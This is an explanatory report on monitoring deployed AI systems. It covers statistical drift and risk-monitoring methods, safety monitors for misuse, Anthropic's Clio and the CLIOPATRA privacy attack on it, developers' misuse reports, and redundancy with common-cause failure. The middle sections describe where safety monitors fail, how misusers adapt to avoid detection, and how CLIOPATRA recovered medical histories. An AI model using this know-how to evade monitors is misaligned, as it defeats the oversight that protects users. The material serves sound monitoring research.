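Hoeffding's inequality is this loose because it has to cover the worst case, a loss that is 1 half the time and 0 the other half, which has a variance of 0.25. A loss that is 1 in only 1% of cases and 0 otherwise has a variance of 0.0099, so its average varies much less. Variance-adaptive bounds use this difference. A textbook example, Bernstein's inequality, gives a correction of √(2σ² ln(1/δ)/n) + ln(1/δ)/(3n), where σ² is the variance.

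| Labelled urgent cases in the trial | Hoeffding correction | Resulting alarm line | Bernstein correction | Resulting alarm line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.9 points | 5.9% | 0.9 points | 2.9% |
| 20,000 | 0.9 points | 2.9% | 0.2 points | 2.2% |

For the clinic, using the better formula helps as much as having twenty times the data. In practice the gain would be a little smaller, because the clinic also has to estimate the variance. In simulations by Podkopaev and Ramdas, variance-adaptive bounds also caught more harmful shifts, using fewer cases.

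The table covers only the correction for the nominal risk. The running risk needs its own correction, which is large in the first weeks. A small tolerance therefore requires many labels. A clinic that sets a one-point tolerance but labels fifty cases a month cannot tell when the assistant exceeds it.

### Adding machine labels

If clinicians can't label enough cases, another model can label more. Some of its labels will be wrong, and a monitor that treated them all as correct would inherit the errors. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a few true labels to measure how far off the machine labels are and subtracts the difference.

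For example, suppose a second language model reviews 1,500 urgent conversations and flags 4% as missed by the assistant. In another 100 that clinicians also label, the model flags 4.5% as missed and the clinicians find 2.5%. The model overstates the rate by two points, so the corrected estimate is 4 − 2 = 2%. On average this estimate is right even if the second model is inaccurate, as long as both groups of conversations come from the same stream. The rest of the procedure is the same as in supervised risk monitoring, including the limit on false alarms.

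A good labelling model makes the estimate less variable, which tightens the bound and triggers the alarm sooner. Zhang and colleagues also use recent data to set a weight that controls how much the estimate relies on machine labels. If the weight is zero, the estimate uses only the true labels.

Two tests each supplied 1 labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per time step. One monitored a small language model that answered exam-style questions, with harder questions mixed in from step 200. The other monitored an image classifier that received increasingly noisy pictures.

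| Test | Running risk passes the limit | Alarm with machine labels added | Alarm with true labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Step 280 | About step 500 | About step 530 |
| Image classifier | Step 600 | About step 760 | About step 800 |

Machine labels shortened the delay from about 250 steps to 220 in the language-model test, and from 200 to 160 in the image test. This reduction of 12% to 20% is useful, but most of the delay remains. A clinic that labelled ten cases a day would need 22 days to collect 220 true labels. Zhang and colleagues also allowed a generous total false alarm probability of 25%, and a hospital that insisted on 5% would have to wait longer.

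The quality of the labelling model affected how soon the alarm came. In the language-model test, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest of five labelling models and at step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. All five are old as of late 2026, so a current model might do better.

Machine labels help less when errors are rare. Suppose a labelling model detects 80% of the assistant's misses and wrongly reports a miss in 2% of the other urgent cases. Its labels match clinicians' 98% of the time, but because misses are rare, about seven in ten of the misses it reports are false. With fifteen machine labels for every true label, the model reduces the variance of the estimate by only about a fifth. Zhang and colleagues show that relying on machine labels also widens the range of values the estimate can take, which loosens the bound. If the reduction in variance is too small to make up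 for this, the alarm comes later than it would with true labels alone.

### How an average hides a late jump

Both procedures monitor the running risk, and an average over the whole deployment responds slowly once the deployment is old. Suppose the assistant misses 1% of urgent cases for 100 weeks, and then a bad update raises the rate to 5%. After k more weeks the running risk, in per cent, is

(100 × 1 + k × 5) / (100 + k)

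This exceeds 2% only when k > 33.3, so the average passes the limit in the 34th week. By then the assistant has missed 3,400 urgent patients, compared with 680 at the nominal rate. This calculation assumes perfect knowledge of every case, so better bounds or more labels cannot shorten the wait. If the same jump had come after 10 weeks, the average would have passed 2% in the fourth week.

So a long good record makes the monitor slower to detect a rise in risk. This delay matters because patients who write in this week are exposed to the current risk, though it might be acceptable if the clinic cared about the total number of misses since launch.

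### Windows, bets and cumulative sums

The simplest remedy is to drop old data. The clinic's seven-day rate does this, so it catches a jump to 3% in about four days. But if the true rate drifts to 1.9%, which is still within tolerance, chance alone will push the weekly figure above 2% about one week in three. The seven-day rate also depends on complete labelling. If clinicians label only 100 urgent cases a week, three misses push it above 2%, which happens in about 8% of weeks at the nominal rate.

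Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the current risk directly, with a method based on betting. Imagine a gambler who starts with €1 and, before each label arrives, stakes some of it on the assistant's risk being above the limit τ. Each label multiplies the gambler's wealth by

1 + λ(z − τ)

where z is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the stake. While the risk stays at or below τ, the bets are at best fair, so the gambler cannot expect to profit. The probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ. An alarm at €20 therefore keeps the chance of ever having a false alarm to 5%.

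The betting test checks whether risk is within the limit at every moment, so one bad period can trigger an alarm even if the long-run average is within the limit. Timans and colleagues tried the test on outlier detection, satellite images and ship turbines. A plain running average of the errors raised false alarms, while the betting test had the shortest detection delays among the methods that guarantee a limit on false alarms.

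Betting alone does not solve the problem of a late jump. The formula that Timans and colleagues use sets the stake to zero whenever the average error so far is below the limit. In the clinic's example, an average taken since launch would not pass 2% until the 34th week, and the gambler would not bet until after that. Timans and colleagues suggest averaging over a recent window instead, which reacts faster but raises the chance of false alarms if the recent cases are misleading.

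A cumulative-sum chart, which dates back to work by Page in 1954, solves the problem by repeatedly starting afresh. Cao uses a version that multiplies a score in the same way as the gambler's wealth, except that whenever the score has dropped below 1, the next multiplication starts from 1. Years of good results therefore cannot drive the score so low that later evidence must first reverse the decline.

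For a limit of 2% and a chart tuned to detect a miss rate of 5%, each miss multiplies the score by 2.5 and each correctly sorted urgent case multiplies it by about 0.97, so about 29 correct cases cancel one miss. At a true miss rate of 2%, there are 49 correct cases for every miss, so the score keeps falling back. At 5%, there are only 19, so the score climbs.

Because the chart keeps restarting, it will eventually raise a false alarm, so its guarantee differs from the gambler's. Cao shows that if the alarm sounds at a score of A, the average time to a false alarm is at least A cases, and the chance of one within the first m cases is at most m/A. If the clinic labels all 2,000 urgent cases a week and sets A to a million, the average time to a false alarm is at least 500 weeks, and the chance of one in the first year is at most 10.4%.

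The detection delay is roughly ln(A)/h cases, where h is the average evidence per case. For a new miss rate r, h = r ln(r/τ) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − τ)). The table applies this formula to a jump in the miss rate after 100 good weeks, with a chart tuned to the new rate. When the clinic labels only 100 cases a week, the table uses a lower A to keep the same 500 weeks.

| New miss rate | Running average passes 2% | Chart, 2,000 labels a week | Chart, 100 labels a week |
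|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Week 34 | 3 days | 7 weeks |
| 3% | Week 101 | 22 days | 49 weeks |

A small rise takes far longer to detect than a large one. The chart is also slower than the seven-day rate at 3%, because its false alarm guarantee holds even if the true rate is exactly at the limit. A clinic could sensibly run both, using an alarm from the seven-day rate as a reason to investigate and an alarm from the chart as a reason to switch the assistant off.

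Detection also depends on the rate a chart is tuned to. If the true rate rises to 3%, the score on a chart tuned to 5% still tends to fall, so the chart may not raise an alarm for a very long time. Cao addresses this by running several charts with different tunings and averaging their scores, which preserves the guarantee but adds a little delay.

Shekhar and Ramdas offer another way to stop a long history from slowing detection. They calculate one confidence sequence forwards from the start and another backwards from the present, and raise an alarm when the two no longer overlap. With forward sequences alone, the delay in detecting a late change grows roughly with the square root of the time before the change. Adding the backward sequence gives a bound on the average delay that does not grow with that time. Here too, the designer accepts an occasional false alarm in order to detect changes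 faster.

### Using drift to decide when to label

Drift can be a good reason to collect labels, even though it is a poor reason to raise an alarm. If the clinic labels every hundredth urgent case, a change that occurs just after one label goes unobserved for the next 99 cases. Cao proves that a delay of this order is unavoidable for any rule that uses only past labels to decide when to label next. A rule that also monitors the inputs can avoid the delay when the harmful change alters them. It labels cases much more often as soon as the inputs look unusual, and raises an alarm only if the labels show that errors have risen.

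Cao tested this on predictions of income and travel time from US survey data, with enough labels for 0.2% to 1% of cases in normal operation. After harmful shifts, the best of three schedules based on past labels took 3.4 to 19.5 times as long to raise an alarm as the rule that monitored the inputs, with the largest gap when labels were scarcest.

The rule does badly when errors rise but the inputs stay the same. In the travel-time task at the smallest budget, it detected no change in any of 500 runs, each lasting 200,000 cases. A hybrid that also used past results to schedule some labels missed the change in only 49 runs. The rule also requests too many labels when drift is harmless. In Washington, DC, where the income model had become more accurate, it requested more than 99% of all possible labels. At the clinic, a flu season could similarly use up the clinicians' time with label requests,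 although it should not cause a false alarm.

### Monitoring without labels

Some organisations get no labels during operation, or get them too late to be useful. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict where the first one will be wrong. Using labelled data from before release, they choose the cut-off score that best separates large errors from small ones. During operation, they track the share of cases above the cut-off and raise an alarm when that share rises too far.

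The second model can be inaccurate as long as it ranks most of the bad cases above the good ones. In tests on four datasets, the error predictors explained less than 30% of the variation in errors. The chosen cut-offs still caught between 40% and 90% of the large errors, and usually no more than a quarter of the flagged cases were false alarms.

The false alarm guarantee now depends on the assumption that the share of cases the second model flags even though the first model handles them well is no higher, on average over the deployment, than it was before release. Suppose a new group of patients writes long, confused messages that the assistant sorts correctly. If the second model has learned to associate confused messages with mistakes, it will flag them and cause a false alarm. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this assumption in their own experiments, but a deployer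 without labels cannot check whether the same is true of its own system.

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to models that keep adjusting themselves during use. Its monitor tracks a stand-in for the error, such as the model's uncertainty. It combines a lower bound on the share of suspicious cases during operation with an upper bound on the share of wrongly suspected cases before release. Zhang and colleagues explain that this requires a somewhat weaker assumption, because wrongly suspected cases may become more common during operation as long as the errors the monitor misses offset the increase.

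Both assumptions protect only against false alarms. If the assistant confidently misreads a new kind of stroke description and the second model doesn't flag it as unusual, both assumptions still hold, but no alarm sounds. In the image test by Zhang and colleagues, the label-free monitor had raised no alarm by the end of the run, while both monitors with true labels had. One test isn't enough to show how often this happens, but the other two monitors needed no such assumption, even with only one true label per step. Label-free monitoring makes sense as a supplement, or as a stopgap until labels arrive.

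### Late labels and labels the system has changed

In medicine and lending, the correct answer is often known only long after the decision. Supervised risk monitoring can handle labels that arrive late and in batches, but if complete labels take two weeks, the alarm comes two weeks later. In that time, an assistant with a 5% miss rate misses another 200 urgent patients. Counting before the labels are complete would not help, because the clinic hears within days about patients who end up in hospital, so an early count would include too many of the worst cases.

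A system's own decisions can also change the labels. Timans and colleagues cite the argument that a useful model should change the world it makes predictions about, so some drift is a sign of success. For example, the assistant marks a patient as urgent, a nurse calls at once, and the patient starts antibiotics the same day. A clinician who later sees a mild infection in the records may label the case routine. If this happened to 500 of the 2,000 urgent patients a week, the clinic would count 20 misses among 1,500 urgent cases, and the measured miss rate would rise from 1% to 1.3% even though the assistant was no worse.

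Lenders have a harder version of the problem because applicants rejected by the scoring model never get the chance to repay. A lender can therefore count the bad loans it made but not the good ones it refused. More data of the same kind will not help, because a statistical bound accounts for random error but not for labels that are systematically missing or wrong.

The clinic can reduce the distortion by asking clinicians to judge the original conversation before they see the assistant's decision or the treatment. Nurses could also phone a random sample of patients whom the assistant sorted as routine. Since misses are rare in that group, the nurses could call patients with worrying symptoms more often, as long as the clinic records each patient's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly. A lender could approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject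 to check whether its model is still right about them, though it would have to accept the extra defaults.

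## How can misuse be monitored when it is rare and deliberate?

A person who misuses the clinic's assistant can react to being monitored, unlike a fault in the assistant. For example, patients who exaggerate to jump the queue may change their stories once the clinic starts checking for exaggeration. Last month's rate of misuse is therefore a poor predictor of next month's.

Misuse also leaves fewer records. An urgent patient whom the assistant misses often appears later in hospital data, so the clinic can count the case. But someone who uses a chatbot to write fraudulent messages has reason to hide it, and the victim may never learn that AI was involved. If the provider doesn't detect the misuse, the conversation stays in the logs as an ordinary one.

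### Monitoring one conversation at a time

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple monitor that runs while a language model generates its output. After each step (which may be a fragment of a word, a line of reasoning or a whole reply), a second model, the scorer, estimates the probability that the output is safe. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this score falls below a threshold λ. The provider can then stop the output, call a stronger checker or ask a person to look.

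A higher threshold catches more misuse but also interrupts more harmless conversations. To set it, the provider collects n conversations labelled as safe and calculates R̂(λ), the share of them that the monitor would flag at any step. It then chooses the largest λ for which

(n / (n + 1)) × R̂(λ) + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the highest acceptable false alarm rate. The term 1/(n + 1) allows for the next safe conversation being a false alarm. With 999 safe conversations and a limit of 1%, the threshold may wrongly flag at most nine of them. With fewer than 99, no threshold can meet a 1% limit.

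This rule keeps the false alarm rate within ε on average over all the calibration samples the provider might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can still produce a monitor that exceeds the limit. Schirmer and colleagues also tested a stricter rule, which requires an upper confidence bound on the false alarm rate to be below ε. At 95% confidence, it allows three false alarms in the same 999 conversations instead of nine.

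Both rules assume that the calibration conversations come from the same stream as later ones. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) shows that false alarms can rise when they don't. Its seven monitors each had a threshold that flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless messages from one public collection of chatbot conversations. On messages from another collection, filtered in the same way, the same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6%.

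A provider can instead calibrate the monitor to limit missed detections, by taking conversations labelled as unsafe and choosing the smallest threshold at which the monitor misses few enough of them. This limit holds only if future misuse resembles the labelled examples, and misusers have a reason to change how they write to avoid detection. A limit on false alarms is easier to trust because honest users have little reason to write differently when they are monitored.

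### How well the scorer has to work

In the first test by Schirmer and colleagues, two language models solved mathematical problems step by step, and a wrong final answer counted as unsafe. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral 7B solved 26%. The scorer was a model trained to judge individual steps of mathematical reasoning. The simple monitor kept false alarms within the chosen limits. When it caught a wrong solution, it usually did so about halfway through.

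Schirmer and colleagues compared it with e-valuator, a more elaborate method that trains a separate estimator for each step and accumulates evidence over time, much as the betting test does. E-valuator caught more of the wrong solutions but raised its alarms much later. One version of e-valuator also exceeded its false alarm limit on Mistral's solutions when that limit was 5% or 10%. Early alarms matter a lot for harmful text because a system cannot take back what the user has already read.

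The second test used harmful conversations, and the results depended heavily on the scorer:

| Data | Scorer | Share of unsafe cases caught |
|---|---|---|
| FineHarm: single exchanges, some harmful | Small model trained on this collection to spot harm word by word | Close to 100% |
| Red-team conversations: people trying to provoke harmful replies over several turns | Llama Guard, a general safety classifier | Below 80% |

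The two results aren't directly comparable, because the conversations differed as well as the scorers. The better scorer had also trained on other examples from the same collection, which is the easiest situation for it. A provider facing a new kind of misuse has no such examples yet. However, Llama Guard dates from 2023, and a current general classifier might do better.

Monitors can miss many more errors when they use a less expensive scorer. Schirmer and colleagues replaced the trained mathematics scorer with Mistral's own confidence in the words it produced, which takes almost no extra computation to obtain. At a false alarm limit of 30%, the monitors then caught about half of the wrong solutions, compared with more than 90% with the trained scorer.

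A high detection rate can overstate how much a monitor adds to a model's own refusals. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, every monitor caught a larger share of the requests that the language model refused than of those it answered. The ratio of the two shares ranged from 1.1 for the best monitor to 6.4 for the worst. A provider should therefore measure detection among the harmful requests that its model answers.

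### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a provider handles 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 are malicious. Its monitor detects 90% of malicious conversations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It therefore flags 90 malicious conversations and 9,999 harmless ones, so only 0.9% of its flags are correct. If the false alarm rate rose to 3% on an unfamiliar stream of conversations, that share would fall to 0.3%.

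For half of its flags to be right, the monitor could wrongly flag only about 1 harmless conversation in 11,000. By the rule of three, showing that its false-alarm rate is that low would take about 33,000 labelled harmless conversations with no false alarms.

Real monitors have the same problem. *SITO* (2026) reports a test of a commercial text-safety service on messages in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian. In three categories, including bullying, 18% to 36% of flags would be correct if 1% of messages were harmful. At the example's rate of 1 in 10,000, only 0.2% to 0.6% of flags would be correct with the same performance. In the other three categories, the service flagged no harmless messages, but each category had fewer than 120 harmless English messages, so the false alarm rate could still be as high as 3.2%. The service also missed about one in nine harmful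 English messages.

Flags of this quality can't justify banning anyone, but they can be used to choose which conversations to review more closely. Suppose a stronger model reviews all 10,089 flagged conversations and keeps 90% of the malicious ones and only 2% of the harmless ones. That leaves 81 malicious and 200 harmless conversations, so 29% of the remaining flags are correct. At two minutes each, a person could read all 281 in a little over nine hours, compared with 336 hours for the original flags. However, the stronger model would discard nine malicious conversations that had been flagged.

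The gain depends on the second model making different mistakes from the first. If both mistake security-related programming questions for hacking, the second model might keep 30% of the false flags, and fewer than 3% of the remaining flags would be correct.

Counting flags by account can help more. Suppose every account has 20 conversations and the 100 malicious conversations come from five accounts. If false alarms are independent, an honest account has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of getting four or more flags, so about two of the 50,000 honest accounts would reach four. The five malicious accounts almost certainly would too. About seven in ten of the accounts with at least four flags would then be malicious, even though fewer than one in a hundred individual flags is correct.

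False alarms tend to cluster in particular accounts, though. A novelist who writes crime fiction or an engineer who tests firewalls may be wrongly flagged in every conversation. If just 100 of the 50,000 honest accounts belong to people like this, the share of account-level flags that are correct falls from 70% to about 5%, so someone still has to read what each flagged account was doing.

Counting suspicious acts can also miss the most dangerous users. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) scored accounts that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had banned for malicious cyber activity. The number of attack techniques an account used was only weakly correlated with its risk score (0.27). The operator of an espionage campaign received the maximum score of 100 but had used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk accounts. That operator stood out for how much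 of the operation the AI carried out by itself.

### Looking for patterns in all the traffic

Some misuse is invisible in any single conversation. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes a tool for finding such cases. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar summaries into clusters, and another model gives each cluster a title and description. Analysts can look at the clusters without deciding beforehand what to search for.

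In one case, *Clio* revealed a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and Anthropic banned them. The researchers also used the tool after releasing a model that could operate a computer and before the 2024 US elections. Both times, they expected new kinds of misuse but did not know which.

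Running the tool over 100,000 conversations cost about $49. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, it put 94% in the right general category. But because it finds patterns across many conversations, it would probably overlook one person planning one serious crime. The researchers also warn that it cannot prove that a kind of misuse is absent. Anthropic does not automatically ban accounts based on clusters.

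### What the developers' reports can show

Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have regularly published accounts of misuse they have stopped. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) presents ten cases, including covert influence campaigns, scams and deceptive job applications. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven areas of harm from December 2025 to August 2026, including cyber operations, fraud and biological misuse.

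These reports are good evidence that particular kinds of misuse happen but poor evidence of how often, because the companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. Detection also depends partly on luck and outside help. OpenAI began investigating a scam network in Cambodia after a lead from WhatsApp (*Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation*, 2026). The scammers may have contacted hundreds of people, but the total losses are unknown.

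Counts of banned accounts look more like statistics. Anthropic (2025) began publishing half-yearly figures in its Transparency Hub with the second half of 2024:

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | – | – |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
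| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, but this doesn't show that misuse did too. In the August 2025 edition, the only stated ground for a ban was a breach of the usage policy. From the January 2026 edition onwards, the grounds also include breaches of the terms of service and use from unsupported regions. The July 2026 edition doesn't break down the 11.4 million banned accounts by reason, so nobody outside the company can tell how many were used for anything harmful.

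The share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled, which may mean the company banned more people by mistake. But applying the 11% to all bans would be unsound, because people who appeal probably differ from those who don't.

Even with fixed rules, a count of detected misuse depends on both the amount of misuse and the chance of detecting it. If 1,000 people misuse a model and the provider catches 30% of them, it reports 300. It would report 600 if the number of misusers doubled, or if it caught 60% of the original 1,000. This problem affects Guru and colleagues' analysis of 832 accounts banned between March 2025 and March 2026. The share at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of that year to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise, and they included only accounts with enough detail to analyse.

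A provider could partly separate the two explanations by running last year's unchanged detector alongside the new one. If the old detector also finds more cases among the same number of conversations, better detection cannot fully explain the increase. Grading severity also helps, because one large operation can do more harm than a thousand small ones. According to BusinessToday's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*, OpenAI rates influence campaigns on a six-point scale and placed a Russian campaign in Category 5, its highest rating so far for a campaign it has disrupted.

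### Estimating the misuse nobody caught

Labelling a sample of flagged cases shows roughly what share of flags are correct. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), a study of people who abuse chatbots, two detectors together flagged 3.00% of users' messages. After people checked samples of the flags, the estimated rate of real mistreatment fell to 0.90%. This estimate still leaves out any mistreatment that neither detector flagged.

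To estimate how many malicious conversations the monitor misses, the provider has to label a random sample of the conversations it did not flag. In the example with 1,000,000 conversations, 989,911 are unflagged and ten of those are malicious. A random sample of 10,000 would contain 0.1 malicious conversations on average, so reviewers would most likely find none. By the rule of three, there could still be up to 297 missed cases. The monitor's detection rate in this example is 90%, but the provider could not rule out a rate as low as 23%.

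To show that the monitor missed fewer than 100 cases of misuse, or about 1 in 10,000, reviewers would have to label about 30,000 samples and find no misuse. At two minutes each, the reading would take about 1,000 hours, or roughly half a year of work for one person. The provider would have to repeat this regularly because misusers adapt.

Reviewers can save time by concentrating on conversations that the monitor almost flagged. Suppose eight of the ten missed cases are among the 20,000 unflagged conversations with the most worrying scores. A random sample of 5,000 of those would contain two cases on average, and multiplying by four gives the correct total of eight. This estimate would be rough, since about one sample in ten would contain no cases. The provider would still have to sample the rest of the traffic to look for kinds of misuse that the monitor doesn't recognise at all.

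A language model can do the first reading of conversations. In *Clio*, a model rated how concerning each conversation in a random sample was, from 1 to 5. The average rating in each cluster broadly agreed with the share of conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged (a correlation of 0.71). But the classifiers had wrongly flagged advice on CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures, and had flagged only 31% of a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.

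But the researchers treated the model's ratings as the truth for this comparison, so a kind of misuse that both the model and the classifiers rated harmless would not show up as a difference. Checking the monitors against outside leads avoids this weakness. If partners and victims report 20 misusers and the provider's monitors had already flagged 12 of them, the monitors' detection rate is perhaps 60%. This check takes very little effort, but it over-represents misuse with a visible victim, and 20 cases allow only a rough estimate.

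### The privacy objection

All of this requires a person or software to read private conversations. Nearly all of the 30,000 conversations in the random sample would come from people who had done nothing wrong, and at the clinic they would contain medical details. People who expect their conversations to be read may also stop asking about the things they most need help with.

Aggregate analysis is meant to reduce the intrusion on users' privacy. In ordinary use, *Clio* discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any cluster description that contains private information. Because misuse is rare, these protections would also remove much of what a safety team is looking for. Anthropic therefore switches them off for safety work and can trace results to individual accounts, but it restricts the results to a small number of authorised staff.

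The ordinary protections may also be weaker than they look. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of Clio on their own computers, targeting invented medical conversations. Knowing only a user's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the conversations and were almost never wrong when they claimed success. The attack worked on fewer conversations when Clio analysed a larger collection.

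Anthropic acknowledged the general risk, commented on how feasible the attack would be in practice, and described further measures, such as better filtering and tighter access. It has since opened the tool, now called Anthropic Insights, to outside studies. In August 2026, it reported that three research institutions had run their own studies on usage data, and that it had commissioned an additional privacy audit. The auditors could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the auditors did not consider outside researchers, or people they know, as possible attackers.

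Annamalai and colleagues favour formal guarantees, which put a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn about one person. *Clio* describes such guarantees as hard to apply to rich written summaries. This disagreement is mainly about published summaries. A formal guarantee would not settle how a safety team should investigate individuals, because the purpose of an investigation is to learn about one account. In investigations, privacy protection has to come from limits on who may look at the data, for what reason, and how long the company keeps it.

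Some organisations have agreements that forbid the provider to keep their data. Anthropic excludes certain customers with such agreements from Clio's safety analysis. If the software company behind the clinic's assistant had such an agreement, the language-model company could not use Clio to find misuse there, and the software company and the clinic would have to look for it themselves.

### Misuse the provider never sees

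A provider can monitor only the conversations that pass through its own systems. When people download a model and run it on their own computers, the developer receives no conversations and has no accounts to ban. None of the methods above, from thresholds to random samples, can estimate how much people misuse downloaded models.

The gap also affects figures for hosted models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that the same people may use different models at different stages of their work. An earlier edition, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025), describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that returned after being disrupted. It used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models. OpenAI could see the prompts but not necessarily the videos. A fall in one provider's count of misuse may therefore mean only that the people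 misusing its models have moved elsewhere.

Evidence about locally run models must come from the places where harm appears, such as messaging services, banks, hospitals and the police. Ziosi and colleagues discuss techniques that embed identifiable patterns in a model's output so that investigators can trace a text or image to the model. These techniques help only after somebody has found the output and suspected that AI produced it, and researchers have not yet worked out how to standardise them. Public incident databases could collect such cases across companies, but reporting is voluntary and the databases' records are incompatible.

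## Does a second system make an AI system fault tolerant?

Monitoring detects a problem after some people have received wrong outputs. A second system can catch a wrong output before anyone receives it, which is why the expert group asked about duplicated and parallel systems and why Article 15 mentions redundancy. But the second system can't catch errors that both systems make, and AI systems share many of their errors.

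### Comparing, voting and running a conventional system alongside

In duplication with comparison, two systems do the same job and a comparator checks whether their outputs match. If they differ, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. The comparator can detect the error but not correct it, so the designer must plan a safe response. Knight and Leveson give two examples in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much for too long, because the crew could land without it. On railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red.

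With three systems, a voter can pass on the output that at least two of them agree on. This masks a fault in any one system, and the service continues without interruption. If each system fails with probability p and the failures are independent, the majority fails when exactly two systems fail or when all three do:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

With the clinic assistant's miss rate of 1%, the formula gives about 0.03%, so three independent assistants would miss 0.6 urgent patients a week instead of 20. Voting changes nothing when p is 50% and makes the result worse when p is higher.

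The parallel system can also be a conventional one. The clinic could run a fixed list of warning phrases, such as "chest pain" and "can't breathe", and treat a conversation as urgent if either the assistant or the list flags it. Suppose the list flags 60% of urgent cases and 3% of routine ones. If it also flags 60% of the urgent cases the assistant misses, the number of missed patients falls from 20 a week to 8, and the nurses get about 2,800 extra calls. But if the assistant mostly misses patients who describe their symptoms in unusual words, the list might catch only two of the 20.

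| Arrangement | Errors it detects | Errors it masks | What gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems and a comparator | Any that make the outputs differ | None, unless a person or another system resolves the disagreement | The same wrong output from both |
| Three systems and a voter | Any that make one output differ from the others | An error in one system | The same wrong output from two or more |
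| AI system and conventional system | Outputs that conflict with the conventional system's rules | Those that the conventional system may override | Cases that the rules do not cover |

Two assistants can be safer than three if someone resolves their disagreements. Two independent assistants would both miss the same urgent patient 0.2 times a week. But each also marks 5% of routine cases as urgent, so they would disagree on about 9,300 routine conversations a week, and a nurse would have to read them all. The three-assistant voter needs no nurse and would also cut routine cases wrongly marked urgent from 4,900 to about 700 a week.

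### Common-cause failure

All these numbers depend on the systems failing independently. The clinic could easily lose that independence by running three copies of the same assistant on three servers. The copies would protect the clinic if a server broke down, but they would do little about a misleading description of a stroke, since they share the same weights and training. Random variation in the model's answers might make the copies disagree occasionally, but not where the model is confidently wrong.

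In what engineers call a common-cause failure, several components fail together for one reason. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration damaged all three parts of a triply redundant system. In the clinic, three different models would still fail together if the chat software cut off the end of long messages, or if the clinic gave them all the same mistaken definition of "urgent".

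### Twenty-seven programmers and a million tests

In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification without talking to each other, and a voter compares the programs' results. Software engineers hoped that the teams would make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption by having 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides, from radar echoes, whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on one million further tests and compared the results with those of a separate, thoroughly tested program.

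The programs were individually very good. Six never failed, and even the worst was right in 99% of tests. However, two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

The shared faults were mostly subtle geometry errors. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but not equivalent on a computer with limited precision. Others overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Every common fault in the preliminary analysis appeared at both universities, so working at different ones did not prevent shared faults. The student with the most experience of real-time programming also shared several faults with others.

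Knight and Leveson showed that one cannot calculate the benefit of voting by multiplying failure rates. They had tested one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience, and did not claim that voting never works.

### Why some inputs are hard for everyone

A year earlier, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had explained how people who work independently can produce programs that fail together. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of all the programmers one might have hired whose program would fail on x. Two programs chosen at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

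E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

If the two systems failed independently, the probability that both fail would be only (E[θ])², the square of the average failure rate. The extra term is the variance of θ, which measures how much inputs differ in difficulty and is zero only if every input is equally hard.

This effect is easy to underestimate. Suppose the clinic draws three assistants from a large pool of models, each of which misses 1% of urgent cases on average. In the table, the models miss cases only within a group of hard cases, and their misses on any one hard case are independent.

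| Share of urgent cases that are hard | Miss rate on hard cases | Missed per week, one assistant | Missed per week, majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 20 | 0.6 |
| 5% | 20% | 20 | 10 |
| 2% | 50% | 20 | 20 |
| 1.25% | 80% | 20 | 22 |

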